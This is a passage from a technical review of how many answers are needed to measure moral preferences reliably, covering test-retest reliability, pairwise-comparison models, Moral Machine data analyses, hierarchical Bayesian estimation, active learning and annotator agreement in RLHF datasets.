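The best design is different if the aim is to learn each person's view. In the example, taking one answer from each of a thousand people would give the wrong view for 15% of them. If each person answers five times and the researchers take the majority, the result will be wrong for only about 3%.

For scores and ratings, the usual measure of success is reliability, the share of variance due to lasting differences, which a test-retest correlation estimates. If the reliability of one answer is *r*, averaging *k* answers divides the noise variance by *k* and leaves the lasting differences intact. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

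reliability of *k* answers = *k**r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the sacrificial dilemmas, the correlation for one rating is 0.66, so five ratings give 3.3/3.64, which is the 0.91 mentioned earlier. The tenth rating would add much less than the second.

The formula assumes equal and independent noise in every answer. If half the noise were shared within a session, five ratings in one sitting would reach a reliability of only 0.76.

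Researchers also use the formula to decide how many people should rate each item, treating disagreement between raters as noise. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' ability to draw, uses it to plan human ratings. In an earlier collection of drawings, two people's creativity ratings correlated at 0.39, so eight ratings per drawing give a reliability of 0.84. The average ratings of another eight people would therefore put the drawings in a similar order, even though individual raters often disagree. If a moral question divides people into two camps, a large panel can measure the average very reliably even though hardly anyone holds the average view.

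Unreliable ratings also limit how well any model can appear to perform. The best possible correlation between a model's predictions and an average rating is the square root of the rating's reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of about 0.14. A perfect model could therefore reach a correlation of only 0.37 with single ratings, compared with 0.87 with averages of twenty ratings.

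Pooling people's answers can partly make up for having few from each person. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with many coins, each tossed twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, nearly all of them must be fair, so even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair. In the same way, someone who chooses A twice in the running example has a 98% chance of favouring A, but in a population where everyone is torn, we would learn nothing about her from the same two answers.

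### Learning how views are spread

Some researchers want to know how many people are firm, how many are torn and which way they lean. Two answers per person are enough to measure the variance between people, but not to describe its shape. Consider two populations:

- Half of the people choose A 85% of the time, and the other half choose it 15% of the time.
- 24.5% of the people always choose A, 24.5% never do, and 51% are completely torn.

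Both populations produce an even split and the same variance. If everyone answers three times, 61.75% of people in either population will give the same answer every time, and every other pattern of answers is also as common in one population as in the other. With four answers each, 52% of people are unanimous in one population and 55% in the other. With ten, the figures are 20% and 49%.

This is an example of a general result by Tian and colleagues, who prove that *k* yes-or-no answers per person reveal only the first *k* moments of the distribution of personal probabilities. The first moment gives the average, the first two together give the variance, and higher ones describe finer details of the shape. They measure the error by how far, on average, people's probabilities would have to shift to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For some populations, this error stays above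 1/(4*k*) however many people take part. This limit is 25 percentage points with one answer each and 2.5 with ten.

The error of a simple histogram of each person's share of A answers shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*k* in the worst case. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the distribution that makes the data most probable, achieves the faster 1/*k* rate when the population is large and each person gives only a few answers. A survey of this kind therefore needs many people as well as several answers from each.

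### Many options, many weights

Most models of moral choice estimate many numbers at once. For a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each of *d* options, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the best achievable total squared error across the scores grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*, where *n* is now the number of comparisons. The squared error of a typical score is therefore proportional to *d*/*n*. Each comparison involves only two options, so with *n* fixed, doubling the number of options halves the number of comparisons per option.

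If the scores are close together and every pair appears equally often, the standard error of the gap between two scores is about 2√((*d* − 1)/*n*). For the eight kidney patients and 8,092 answers in Freedman and colleagues' study, that is about 0.06. Using only the 289 direct comparisons of a pair would give a standard error of 0.12. The other answers add precision because comparing both A and B with C also gives information about A against B. The real errors must be larger than 0.06, because the patients' scores were far apart and each respondent supplied 28 of the answers.

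The error also depends on which pairs of options the survey compares. Shah and colleagues find that comparing all pairs is efficient, as is comparing every option with one central option. A chain, in which each option is compared only with its neighbours, is inefficient because errors build up along it. With eight options, a chain needs seven times as many answers as a survey of all pairs to estimate the gap between its two end options equally accurately.

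The accuracy of indirect comparisons depends on the model that links them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that if researchers drop the Bradley-Terry formula and keep only weaker assumptions about the order of the options, the error for some choices of pairs never falls to zero, even with unlimited answers. Part of the precision of a Bradley-Terry fit therefore comes from its assumptions.

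Models that score options by their attributes have fewer numbers to estimate. The amount that one answer reveals about a weight depends on how much the two options differ in that attribute and on how predictable the answer is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula for the information in an answer. For a single weight, it is

information = P(1 − P) × (difference in the attribute)²

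where P is the chance of choosing A. If the difference in the attribute is the same, an answer at a score gap of 3 is worth less than a fifth of an answer at a gap of 0. This is why close calls are the most informative, even though people waver on them.

Suppose, for example, that each patient has or lacks several traits, each independently present in half of the patients, and that P(1 − P) averages 0.2. The standard error of each weight is then about √(10/*n*), which is 0.1 for a thousand answers. For the 60 answers in one session of the kidney studies, it would be 0.41, too large to reliably distinguish a weight of 0.2 from a weight of 1.

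Adding more traits of this kind makes each weight only slightly less precise, but predictions get worse because the errors in all the weights add up. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the predicted gap between two random patients is about 0.16 with five traits and 0.32 with twenty. Keeping it at 0.16 with twenty traits would take 4,000 answers.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in *d* weights is at most a constant times

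√((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

The constant depends heavily on how extreme the scores can be. If their limit rises from near 0 to 3, the guarantee requires about thirty times as many answers. The formula also measures error only in the directions that the data cover. If every older patient in a survey has waited longer, no number of answers will show whether respondents care about age or waiting time.

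These results assume that all the answers are independent draws from a single set of weights. In practice, people's weights differ and each person gives many answers, so the trade-off between the number of people and the number of answers per person applies here too. Suppose the weight on a trait varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. If 289 people answer 28 questions each, the standard error of the average weight is about 0.07, roughly twice what we would get by treating the 8,092 answers as independent.

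### Subgroups, interactions and rare cases

Dividing a sample into groups makes every estimate less precise. If an estimate from the whole sample has a standard error of 1 point, an estimate from each half has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2 points. Detecting a difference between men and women therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, detecting its difference from everyone else takes eleven times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

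Interactions between attributes raise the same difficulty. A respondent may care about a patient's age only if the patient has dependents, so a researcher has to compare the effect of age in patients with and without dependents. Nine attributes also form 36 pairs and 84 triples. If no interactions exist and a researcher tests all 36 pairs at the 5% level, she should expect about two false positives.

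Even very large datasets contain few answers about most specific cases. The Moral Machine collected an average of only 1.5 decisions for each of its 26 million possible dilemmas. Measuring opinion on one dilemma to within five percentage points either way takes about 400 answers. Doing so for every dilemma would take over 10 billion answers, about 260 times as many as the site collected. A model can still predict the answers to rare dilemmas by combining weights learned from common ones, but those predictions may be wrong if people treat the rare combination of features as a special case.

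Rare cases are especially risky when a system chooses the option with the highest estimated score, because an option with few answers may score highest by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options in which this rule gives a poor result on average at every sample size. They propose penalising options whose scores are uncertain. This may be sensible for a chatbot that can choose among many replies, but in kidney allocation it would count against patients simply because the survey included few people like them.

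### When answers share their errors

Nearly all of these calculations rely on errors being independent, which is clearly untrue of repeated answers from one person. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* gives the example of someone who doesn't discriminate between bad options, and so tends to make the same kind of error throughout a survey. In the running example, a researcher who treats 1,000 answers from 100 people as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the true figure is 3.7.

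Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined this mistake in AI model testing. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches multiplied the number of ratings needed to show that one simulated model was better than another by two to five, depending on the measure. This correction is possible only if the dataset records who gave each rating.

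Errors can also be shared by different people, for example if a news story about organ donation influences everyone who answers that week. If the answers of any two respondents have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is

*q*(1 − *q*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the variance approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*ρ*, so the survey can never be more precise than one with 1/*ρ* independent respondents. A correlation of 0.001 would be too small to notice, but with it a million respondents would give no more precision than a thousand independent ones. Running the survey in several different weeks would reduce this error, because each week would bring different news.

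## Fitting models to moral choices: what large and small datasets recover

The formulas in the previous section assume that researchers have chosen the right kind of model and only have to estimate its weights. But nobody knows in advance which features of a moral choice people respond to, or how those features combine. A very large dataset can help by showing where a simple model goes wrong. To find such errors, Agrawal and colleagues compared simple models with a neural network at many sample sizes, using the Moral Machine's 15.2 million decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

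### Small samples favour simple models

Their main simple model, called the hybrid, has 22 weights, made up of a value for each of the 20 kinds of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The neural network has more than 3,000 parameters and can combine the same information in almost any way. The researchers trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so no model could score well by memorising people's answers to particular dilemmas.

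With little data, the simple models predicted much better than the network. More data barely improved the simple models, but the network kept improving and eventually overtook them. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier analysis of 12.5 million of these decisions, reports that the network pulls ahead above about 100,000 decisions.

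A model's error has two parts. One comes from patterns that the model can't represent, and it stays the same however much data there is. The other is sampling error in the weights. If a Bradley-Terry model with *d* weights has the right form, the typical sampling error in a predicted score gap is about

√(*d* / (*n* × P(1 − P)))

With 22 weights, 10,000 answers and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, the error in the log-odds is 0.1, which changes a predicted percentage by less than three points. More answers would therefore improve the hybrid model only a little. If the same rule applied to the network, it would need more than a million answers to be equally precise. The rule overestimates that number because many of the network's parameters have overlapping effects, but it explains why the network does so much worse than the hybrid model when there are few answers.

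Agrawal and colleagues also gave the network six extra inputs marking the contrasts that the site's designers had built in, such as old against young. This network did better than the original on small samples and about equally well on large ones. The original network could apparently learn the contrasts, but only from a lot of data. Someone who already knows which contrasts matter can fit a good model with far fewer answers.

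### Using the network to correct the simple model

The network predicts better than the simple model, but nobody can read moral principles from its 3,000 parameters. The researchers therefore used the network to find out what the simple model was missing, a method they call Scientific Regret Minimization.

The usual way to improve a model is to look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. In a large dataset, many of those cases are flukes. Let *f* be the true share of people who would spare the left-hand group in a dilemma, *y* the recorded share, *g* the simple model's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise in *y*. Then

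average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

Suppose 100 people respond to each of 10,000 dilemmas, and the true share in each is 30%. The recorded shares have a standard error of 4.6 points, but the most extreme will typically be about 18 points off by chance alone. A researcher who studies only the largest discrepancies will therefore spend much of her time trying to explain sampling error.

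Agrawal and colleagues instead compare the simple model with the network's prediction, which they call *f̂*. They recommend this when

average of [2(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*) + (*f̂* − *f*)²] < σ²

The left side contains the network's squared error and a term for any overlap between its errors and the simple model's. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the overlap averages out, and the condition is that the network's squared error is smaller than the noise in the data. For example, if a dilemma splits respondents 30–70 and has fewer than about 230 of them, a network that is typically off by three points is a better guide than the recorded share. With 2,500 respondents, the recorded share has a standard error of 0.9 points and is the better guide, as long as the respondents answered independently.

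A network that copied the simple model exactly would satisfy the inequality, because the overlap term would be large and negative, but comparing the two models would reveal nothing. Researchers also can't check the inequality directly, because they don't know *f*. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the simple model. That condition rules out an exact copy, but a network that is off by ten points can beat a simple model that is off by twenty and still be less accurate than the data. In their simulations, where the curve was known, the method worked as expected once the network's error fell below the noise.

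In one dilemma from the 2019 analysis, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 41% of users would save the woman, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between her and the cat. The network predicted 80%, and 78% of users did save her. Several of the largest differences between the models' predictions had this form, so the researchers added a rule to the simple model that favours humans over animals regardless of other circumstances. They then compared the models again, and in the later study they repeated this process for four rounds.

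### How much the extra data bought

| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values for the 20 characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid plus the six built-in contrasts | 76.0% |
| Plus more specific contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
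| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final simple model matched the network but was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the hybrid. Since the hybrid already did well on small samples, a tiny fraction of the data was enough to achieve nearly all of the predictive accuracy.

Part of the reason is that no model can be much more accurate without information about the person answering. Agrawal and colleagues estimated an upper limit of 80.4% by predicting, for each dilemma, whatever most of its respondents had chosen. This figure is too high, because they used the same answers to make the predictions and to test them. If three people answer a dilemma on which opinion is split 70–30, this method will be right 79% of the time on average, although nobody could predict new answers with more than 70% accuracy. The true limit is therefore between 76.8% and 80.4%, and the final models may be very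 close to it.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the improvement occurred. When the choice was between a woman and a cat, the correction changed which one the model predicted most people would spare. A car that followed the uncorrected model would have hit the woman. Such dilemmas are too rare for the correction to raise overall accuracy much.

A standard statistical search did worse with the same data. The researchers started with the hybrid's features and all their two-way and three-way combinations, then repeatedly discarded those whose effect might be zero. The result was at best 75.9% accurate, slightly worse than adding the six contrasts alone. Common measures that penalise complexity don't help either when samples are this large. The penalty for the network's 3,000 extra parameters, spread over millions of answers, was less than 0.003 per answer on the researchers' scale, whereas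 its better fit was worth 0.05.

Agrawal and colleagues describe their final model as entirely interpretable. It has about 210 weights, and its value for a dog (0.33) is higher than its value for an old man (0.27). A separate term for humans against animals reverses this order when a dilemma sets one against the other. The terms overlap, so other sets of weights would predict equally well. We can read the model's predictions for a given dilemma, but it would be a mistake to treat a single weight as the moral value people place on a character.

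### Testing three discoveries on new people

This dataset has more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features, so a search through it will turn up many patterns that aren't real. The researchers therefore chose three patterns, registered their predictions in advance and tested them on 1,956 paid online workers. They excluded anyone who more than once chose to kill everyone when they could have saved everyone.

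People don't extend their usual preference for humans over animals to criminals. Participants in an experiment chose whether to save a dog or a human, with 326 answers per dilemma. They saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than homeless men, old men or other men in the same situation, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

Another involved dilemmas without a crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman and could hit a man instead, participants treated her as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. When it was heading for the man, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally, saving him 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25% for the two versions with a signal. The same happened with large and athletic people, and all eight results matched the predictions.

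The evidence for the remaining pattern is less clear. On the Moral Machine, users were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally if no adult was with them. The researchers found three of the four significant differences they predicted, and found no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they expected none. But the differences in their table of results run in the opposite direction from the Moral Machine data. For example, participants saved a boy crossing illegally 71% of the time when an adult was with him and 64% when he was alone. The text describes the opposite result, so the table's column headings may be in the wrong order.

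Finding these patterns took millions of answers, but testing them took only 326 to 489 per dilemma. A large dataset is most useful here for suggesting what to test, and researchers can then run the tests on a much smaller, more carefully recruited sample.

The experiment also shows how much the share of people choosing an option can depend on who is asked. When a car was heading for a criminal crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit a dog, 37% of Moral Machine users saved the criminal, compared with 63% of the paid workers. Both figures have standard errors below three percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap. The workers had also passed attention checks and saw a different mix of dilemmas. Both groups valued criminals less than other people, but a machine trained on the users' choices would save the dog, while one trained on the workers' choices would save the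 criminal.

### The dilemma with 649 answers

The hybrid model's largest error in the dataset was on a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 recorded answers, 99.4% were to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas with equal numbers of humans and pets, no crossing signal and at least 50 respondents. In those, the share of answers that were to kill the humans ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%. The network predicted 16.8% for the original dilemma.

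Independent response noise can't produce such a result, although the researchers conclude that the data for this dilemma are noisy. If the true share is 16.8%, the standard error with 649 respondents is 1.5 points, and the recorded share is about 56 standard errors away. Even if everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the share would have been close to 50%. Swapped labels don't explain the result either, because then only 0.6% would have killed the humans, also far outside the range for similar dilemmas.

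The paper gives no cause, but 649 answers is suspiciously many for this dilemma. With no crossing signal, a dilemma with one man and one dog drew about 3,900 answers for each position of the car. A specific group of four people facing a specific group of four pets should be much rarer, coming up about eight times if the software chose group sizes and characters evenly. A person or a program may have submitted the same answer more than 600 times, with ordinary users supplying the rest. Four of the 649 answers spared the humans, which is not far from the six or seven we would expect from eight ordinary users.

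The second-largest error fits the same explanation. In that dilemma, an old woman and a pregnant woman are crossing illegally, with a dog and a cat on the other side. Only 5.1% of 924 answers chose to kill the humans, compared with 15% to 36% in 12 similar dilemmas. By the same reasoning, this dilemma should have drawn about 290 answers. If all 47 answers that chose to kill the humans came from 290 ordinary users, the rate among those users was 16%, within the range for the similar dilemmas. The supplement lists other suspiciously uniform results. In one dilemma, none of 1,124 answers chose to kill the left-hand group, although the network predicted 44%.

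Whatever the cause, the 649 answers weren't independent, and if they included copies, each copy moved the estimate further from the truth. A researcher can check for this problem by comparing the number of answers to each question with the number the survey was designed to produce. She can also put the dilemma to a hundred new people, whose answers would have a standard error of about four percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 17% from 99%.

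The network was hardly affected, because it had to fit this dilemma with the same parameters as thousands of similar ones, and 649 answers are a tiny part of 15 million. This works only when the error is confined to a few dilemmas. If a tenth of all users had killed the humans as a joke, the network would have learned from those answers as well as the sincere ones, and comparing the two models would not have revealed the error. The network may also miss real exceptions. If people did judge one rare combination of characters differently from all similar ones, the network would predict their judgment wrongly even though the data recorded it correctly.

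### Automating the search

In the original method, a researcher reads through the two models' disagreements and thinks of a rule that would resolve them. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a language model for this step. The language model receives the code of a simple model and a set of cases that the simple model predicts badly, and proposes changes to the code. The reference predictions come from Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments. The paper reports that the resulting models predict as well as Centaur and remain interpretable.

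Binz and colleagues (2025) had earlier used Centaur in this way, with more human involvement, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their example was a study of choices between products with several attributes, so it doesn't show how well the method works for moral choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a system called GeCCo needs no further training. It prompts a language model to write psychological models as code, and these matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by hand.

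A reference model trained on other experiments could reduce the number of answers that a new study needs, but it could also bring in errors from those experiments. Some of the largest sets of choice data come from online panels, including the more than 13,000 gambling problems that *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes. The example of the criminal and the dog shows that different groups recruited online can give quite different answers. If the reference model has learned the habits of one group, the automated search will build them into the simple model as if everyone shared them.

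### Learning one person's values from eight answers

All the models so far in this section make the same prediction for everyone who faces a given dilemma. Predicting what a particular person would choose is harder, because a Moral Machine session contains only 13 dilemmas. Fitting 18 or more weights to 13 answers gives very poor estimates.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model replaces the 20 characters with more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as human, female and a doctor. Each person has their own weights on these features. The model assumes that the weights vary across a group according to a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's centre and width from everyone's answers while also estimating each person's weights. A person's estimated weights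 depend mostly on the group when they have given few answers, and increasingly on their own answers as they give more.

For a single weight, and treating all errors as bell-shaped, the calculation is

estimate = group average + *B* × (estimate from the person's own answers − group average)

*B* = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of the person's own estimate)

The model also learns which weights tend to correlate across people. Kim and colleagues expect, for instance, that people who value infants highly will also value pregnant women highly. A person's answer about one group therefore changes the model's estimate for the other, even if that person has never faced a dilemma involving the second group.

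To test the hierarchical model, the researchers sampled from 10,000 Moral Machine users. They trained it on the first eight answers from each of 4 to 128 people, then predicted the same people's remaining five. It predicted better than a model with one set of weights for everyone, so people's own answers contained useful information about them. It also predicted better than separate models for each person, and it was the only model whose predictions about a given person improved as the researchers added other people. With 128 people, it learned from only 1,024 answers, far fewer than the 100,000 at which the neural network overtook the simple models.

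The five test answers came from the same session as the eight training answers, so noise shared within a session may have made the predictions look better. A test on answers from another day would show how much of the advantage reflects lasting differences between people.

### Who loses when estimates borrow from the group

Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for people who are far from the group's average. Suppose the weights on some feature average 1 in a group, with a standard deviation of 1, and one woman's true weight is −1. As in the previous section's example, an estimate based only on her answers has an error variance of about 10 divided by the number of answers, though this is rough when there are very few.

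| Answers from her | Share of the estimate that comes from her own answers | Average estimate of her weight (true value −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | +0.1 |
| 60 | 86% | −0.7 |
| 300 | 97% | −0.9 |

After eight answers, the model's estimate of her weight will on average have the wrong sign. Borrowing reduces the average squared error across the whole group from 1.25 to 0.56, but for her it raises the error from 1.25 to 1.48. People more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average, about 7% of the group, would be better off with estimates based only on their own answers. Asking her more questions would help, but asking more people the same eight wouldn't, because that would only locate the group average more precisely and the model would still pull her estimate towards it.

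Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions the assumption that people's values lie close to a group norm. She fitted Kim and colleagues' model to the choices of 201 people who had driven through dilemmas in virtual reality. The original model starts from the assumption that people differ little from one another. Predictions improved significantly when she replaced this with an assumption that allows large differences, as we would expect if the original model had been pulling its estimates of people's values too strongly towards the average.

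She also tried using people's own statements in the model. Participants had rated their agreement with general principles, for example on whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Starting each person's estimate halfway between these ratings and the group average gave the highest accuracy in her study, 85.5%, but the result varied a lot depending on which answers she used for training. A questionnaire may therefore provide some of the information that a minority member's few choices can't, though only for people whose stated principles match what they do.

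The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) simulated populations whose values followed either a bell curve or various lopsided distributions. The researchers gave the hierarchical model the correct average and spread, but it always assumed a bell curve. In every population, it beat separate models of each person, but in the lopsided populations a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated people did better still.

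That network had no information about the person whose answer it was predicting, so it gave the same prediction for everyone who faced a given dilemma. Training it briefly on eight of a person's answers made no significant difference. If such a model always predicts the majority's choice and 80% of people make that choice, it will be 80% accurate overall but wrong about every dissenter. Researchers have to report accuracy for minorities separately to show whether a model represents them.

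The kidney study in which separate models of each person beat a pooled one is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings, because it had at least 180 answers per person and its pooled model used the same weights for everyone. With that many answers, data from the group would add almost nothing to what can be learned from a person's own choices.

### Choosing the next question

A researcher who can ask only a few questions can use active learning, in which an algorithm draws on a person's answers so far to choose the question that should reveal most about their remaining preferences. Suppose we want to know how many extra years on the waiting list would make up for five fewer years of life gained, and we know the answer is between 0 and 10. A question about 5 years cuts the range in half, the next halves it again, and after ten questions the range is about a thousandth of its original width.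 With ten questions at random points, it would still be about a sixth of that width.

This method works perfectly only if every answer is correct, because one early mistake would send all the later questions into the wrong half of the range. More careful versions treat each answer as evidence and don't rule out the other half, but they still rely on the person's values staying the same and on the model having the right form.

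In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for moral choices. They simulated people who compared cases with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One algorithm chose the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain. A Bayesian algorithm tracked which sets of weights were still plausible and chose the question that would best distinguish them. The researchers compared both with random questions by checking how well the fitted models predicted 1,000 new choices.

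When the simulated people changed their values partway through a session, the algorithms' performance depended on the timing of the change and the number of features. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian algorithm typically outperformed random questions again within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both algorithms often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions to refine an outdated estimate of the person's values.

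The advantage also shrank or disappeared when the model had the wrong form. The researchers simulated people who used cut-offs, people who gave a feature more weight in some circumstances, and people who considered facts that the survey didn't record. The more the simulated people departed from the model, the less the algorithms gained over random questions. With cut-offs and only a few features, the algorithms sometimes did worse than random questions.

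The Bayesian algorithm kept its advantage even with a lot of response noise if a person's weights were fixed and randomness affected only the final comparison. But when the weights fluctuated from one question to the next, neither algorithm beat random questions in most of the simulations. Repeating questions could show which case is closer to reality, because fluctuating weights should make people answer less consistently when two patients differ in many respects than when they differ in few, even if the overall gap is the same.

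All the participants in this study were simulated, and some changed their values in extreme ways, such as suddenly ignoring every feature but one. The retests described earlier suggest that most real changes are smaller, so the results on changing values are probably too pessimistic for most people. The concern about the form of the model is harder to dismiss, since half of the people interviewed about kidney patients used cut-offs or similar rules.

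Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent answers and using models that allow for a wider range of rules. Researchers can also choose some questions at random. An algorithm that picks close calls collects few answers about easy cases, which makes people seem less consistent than they are, and the answers are useful mainly for fitting the model used to choose the questions. Answers to random questions give a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong. If the model has the wrong form, other researchers can use those answers to fit a better one.

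## Ratings used to train and test deployed systems

Developers also train chatbots on human choices, usually between two replies to the same prompt. An annotator, someone paid or recruited to judge replies, reads both and picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any reply a score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the usual assumption that people choose between replies as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

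Some comparisons are about accuracy or style, while others call for a moral judgement, such as whether a reply is harmful or how a chatbot should handle a request for controversial advice. The standard method pools all the answers without recording who gave which, so it can't distinguish noise in each rater's answers from disagreement between raters.

### How often annotators agree with one another

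*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates from early work on preference-based training. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) reported 73% to 77% for comparisons of summaries, and Bai and colleagues (2022) reported 63% for comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. If every comparison were equally divisive, 63% agreement would mean that about three quarters of annotators preferred the same reply in each one.

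These rates also depend on how developers choose their annotators. When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the screening suited their purpose. But agreement among annotators selected this way doesn't show how much the public agrees.

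For more recent figures, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, measured human agreement in 20 datasets. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

| Dataset | What people judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples | Everyday moral conflicts | 0.38 |
| MultiPref | Replies from language models | 0.28 |
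| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 |
| T2I-DPO | Generated images | 0.12 |
| T2V-Preference | Generated videos | 0.04 |

If annotators choose each of two options equally often, an alpha of 0.28 corresponds to 64% agreement, about the same as the 63% from 2022. The conversion changes when one option is more common. If 80% of all ratings were "safe", two annotators who rated at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, and an alpha of 0.20 would correspond to 74% agreement. Annotators can therefore agree on a high percentage of ratings even when they do only slightly better than chance.

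### How often annotators agree with themselves

In a small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first rated one reply only slightly better, and 74% otherwise. People were also least consistent on close decisions about kidney patients.

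With so few comparisons, the standard error of the overall rate is at least five percentage points. A change to "about the same" also seems to count as a failure to repeat the preference, so people may look less consistent than they would in a forced choice. Even so, the 68% rate is close to the 63% agreement between different annotators. If both rates applied to the same comparisons, the subtraction that Saravanan and colleagues propose would attribute only five percentage points of disagreement to lasting differences between people. Because the rates come from different tasks, this only suggests that response noise could account for much of the disagreement in training data.

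Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't express a preference. They draw on opinion survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several issues were barely related from one time to another. Some respondents had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. An annotator who must rate two routine greetings may also have no preference. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably learn from an annotator who chooses A 75% of the time because she weighs real considerations differently each time. They object to learning in the same way from random answers or answers that follow the order of presentation.

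Annotators can also disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so a retest would not reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, but not one about values.

### Datasets that record who answered

To study such causes, researchers need to know which answers came from the same person. Three datasets record this, but they differ greatly in how their answers are spread across people.

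| Dataset | Raters per item | Answers per rater |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 conversations |
| PRISM | 1 | About five conversations |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 for more than 2,500 sets of replies | Many conversations |

In DICES-350, 123 people from varied backgrounds each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. This lets a researcher separate each rater's general strictness from disagreements about particular conversations. The researcher can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is response noise unless people judge some conversations twice. Comparisons between groups of raters are also imprecise. On a conversation that splits opinion evenly, the difference between two halves of the panel has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

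PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants rated the replies in their own conversations from 1 to 100. These ratings show what users think of replies to their own questions, but they mix differences between raters with differences between topics. Broukhim and colleagues had other people rate 100 of the exchanges. Those who heard the replies as audio rated them about seven points higher on average than the original users had, while the average difference for those who read them was less than half a point. The readers and the original users may still have disagreed about individual replies, since differences in opposite directions cancel in an average.

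*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Ten raters per set of replies are too few to measure opinion on any one set accurately, since the standard error is 16 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. But thousands of such sets can show which kinds of reply divide people.

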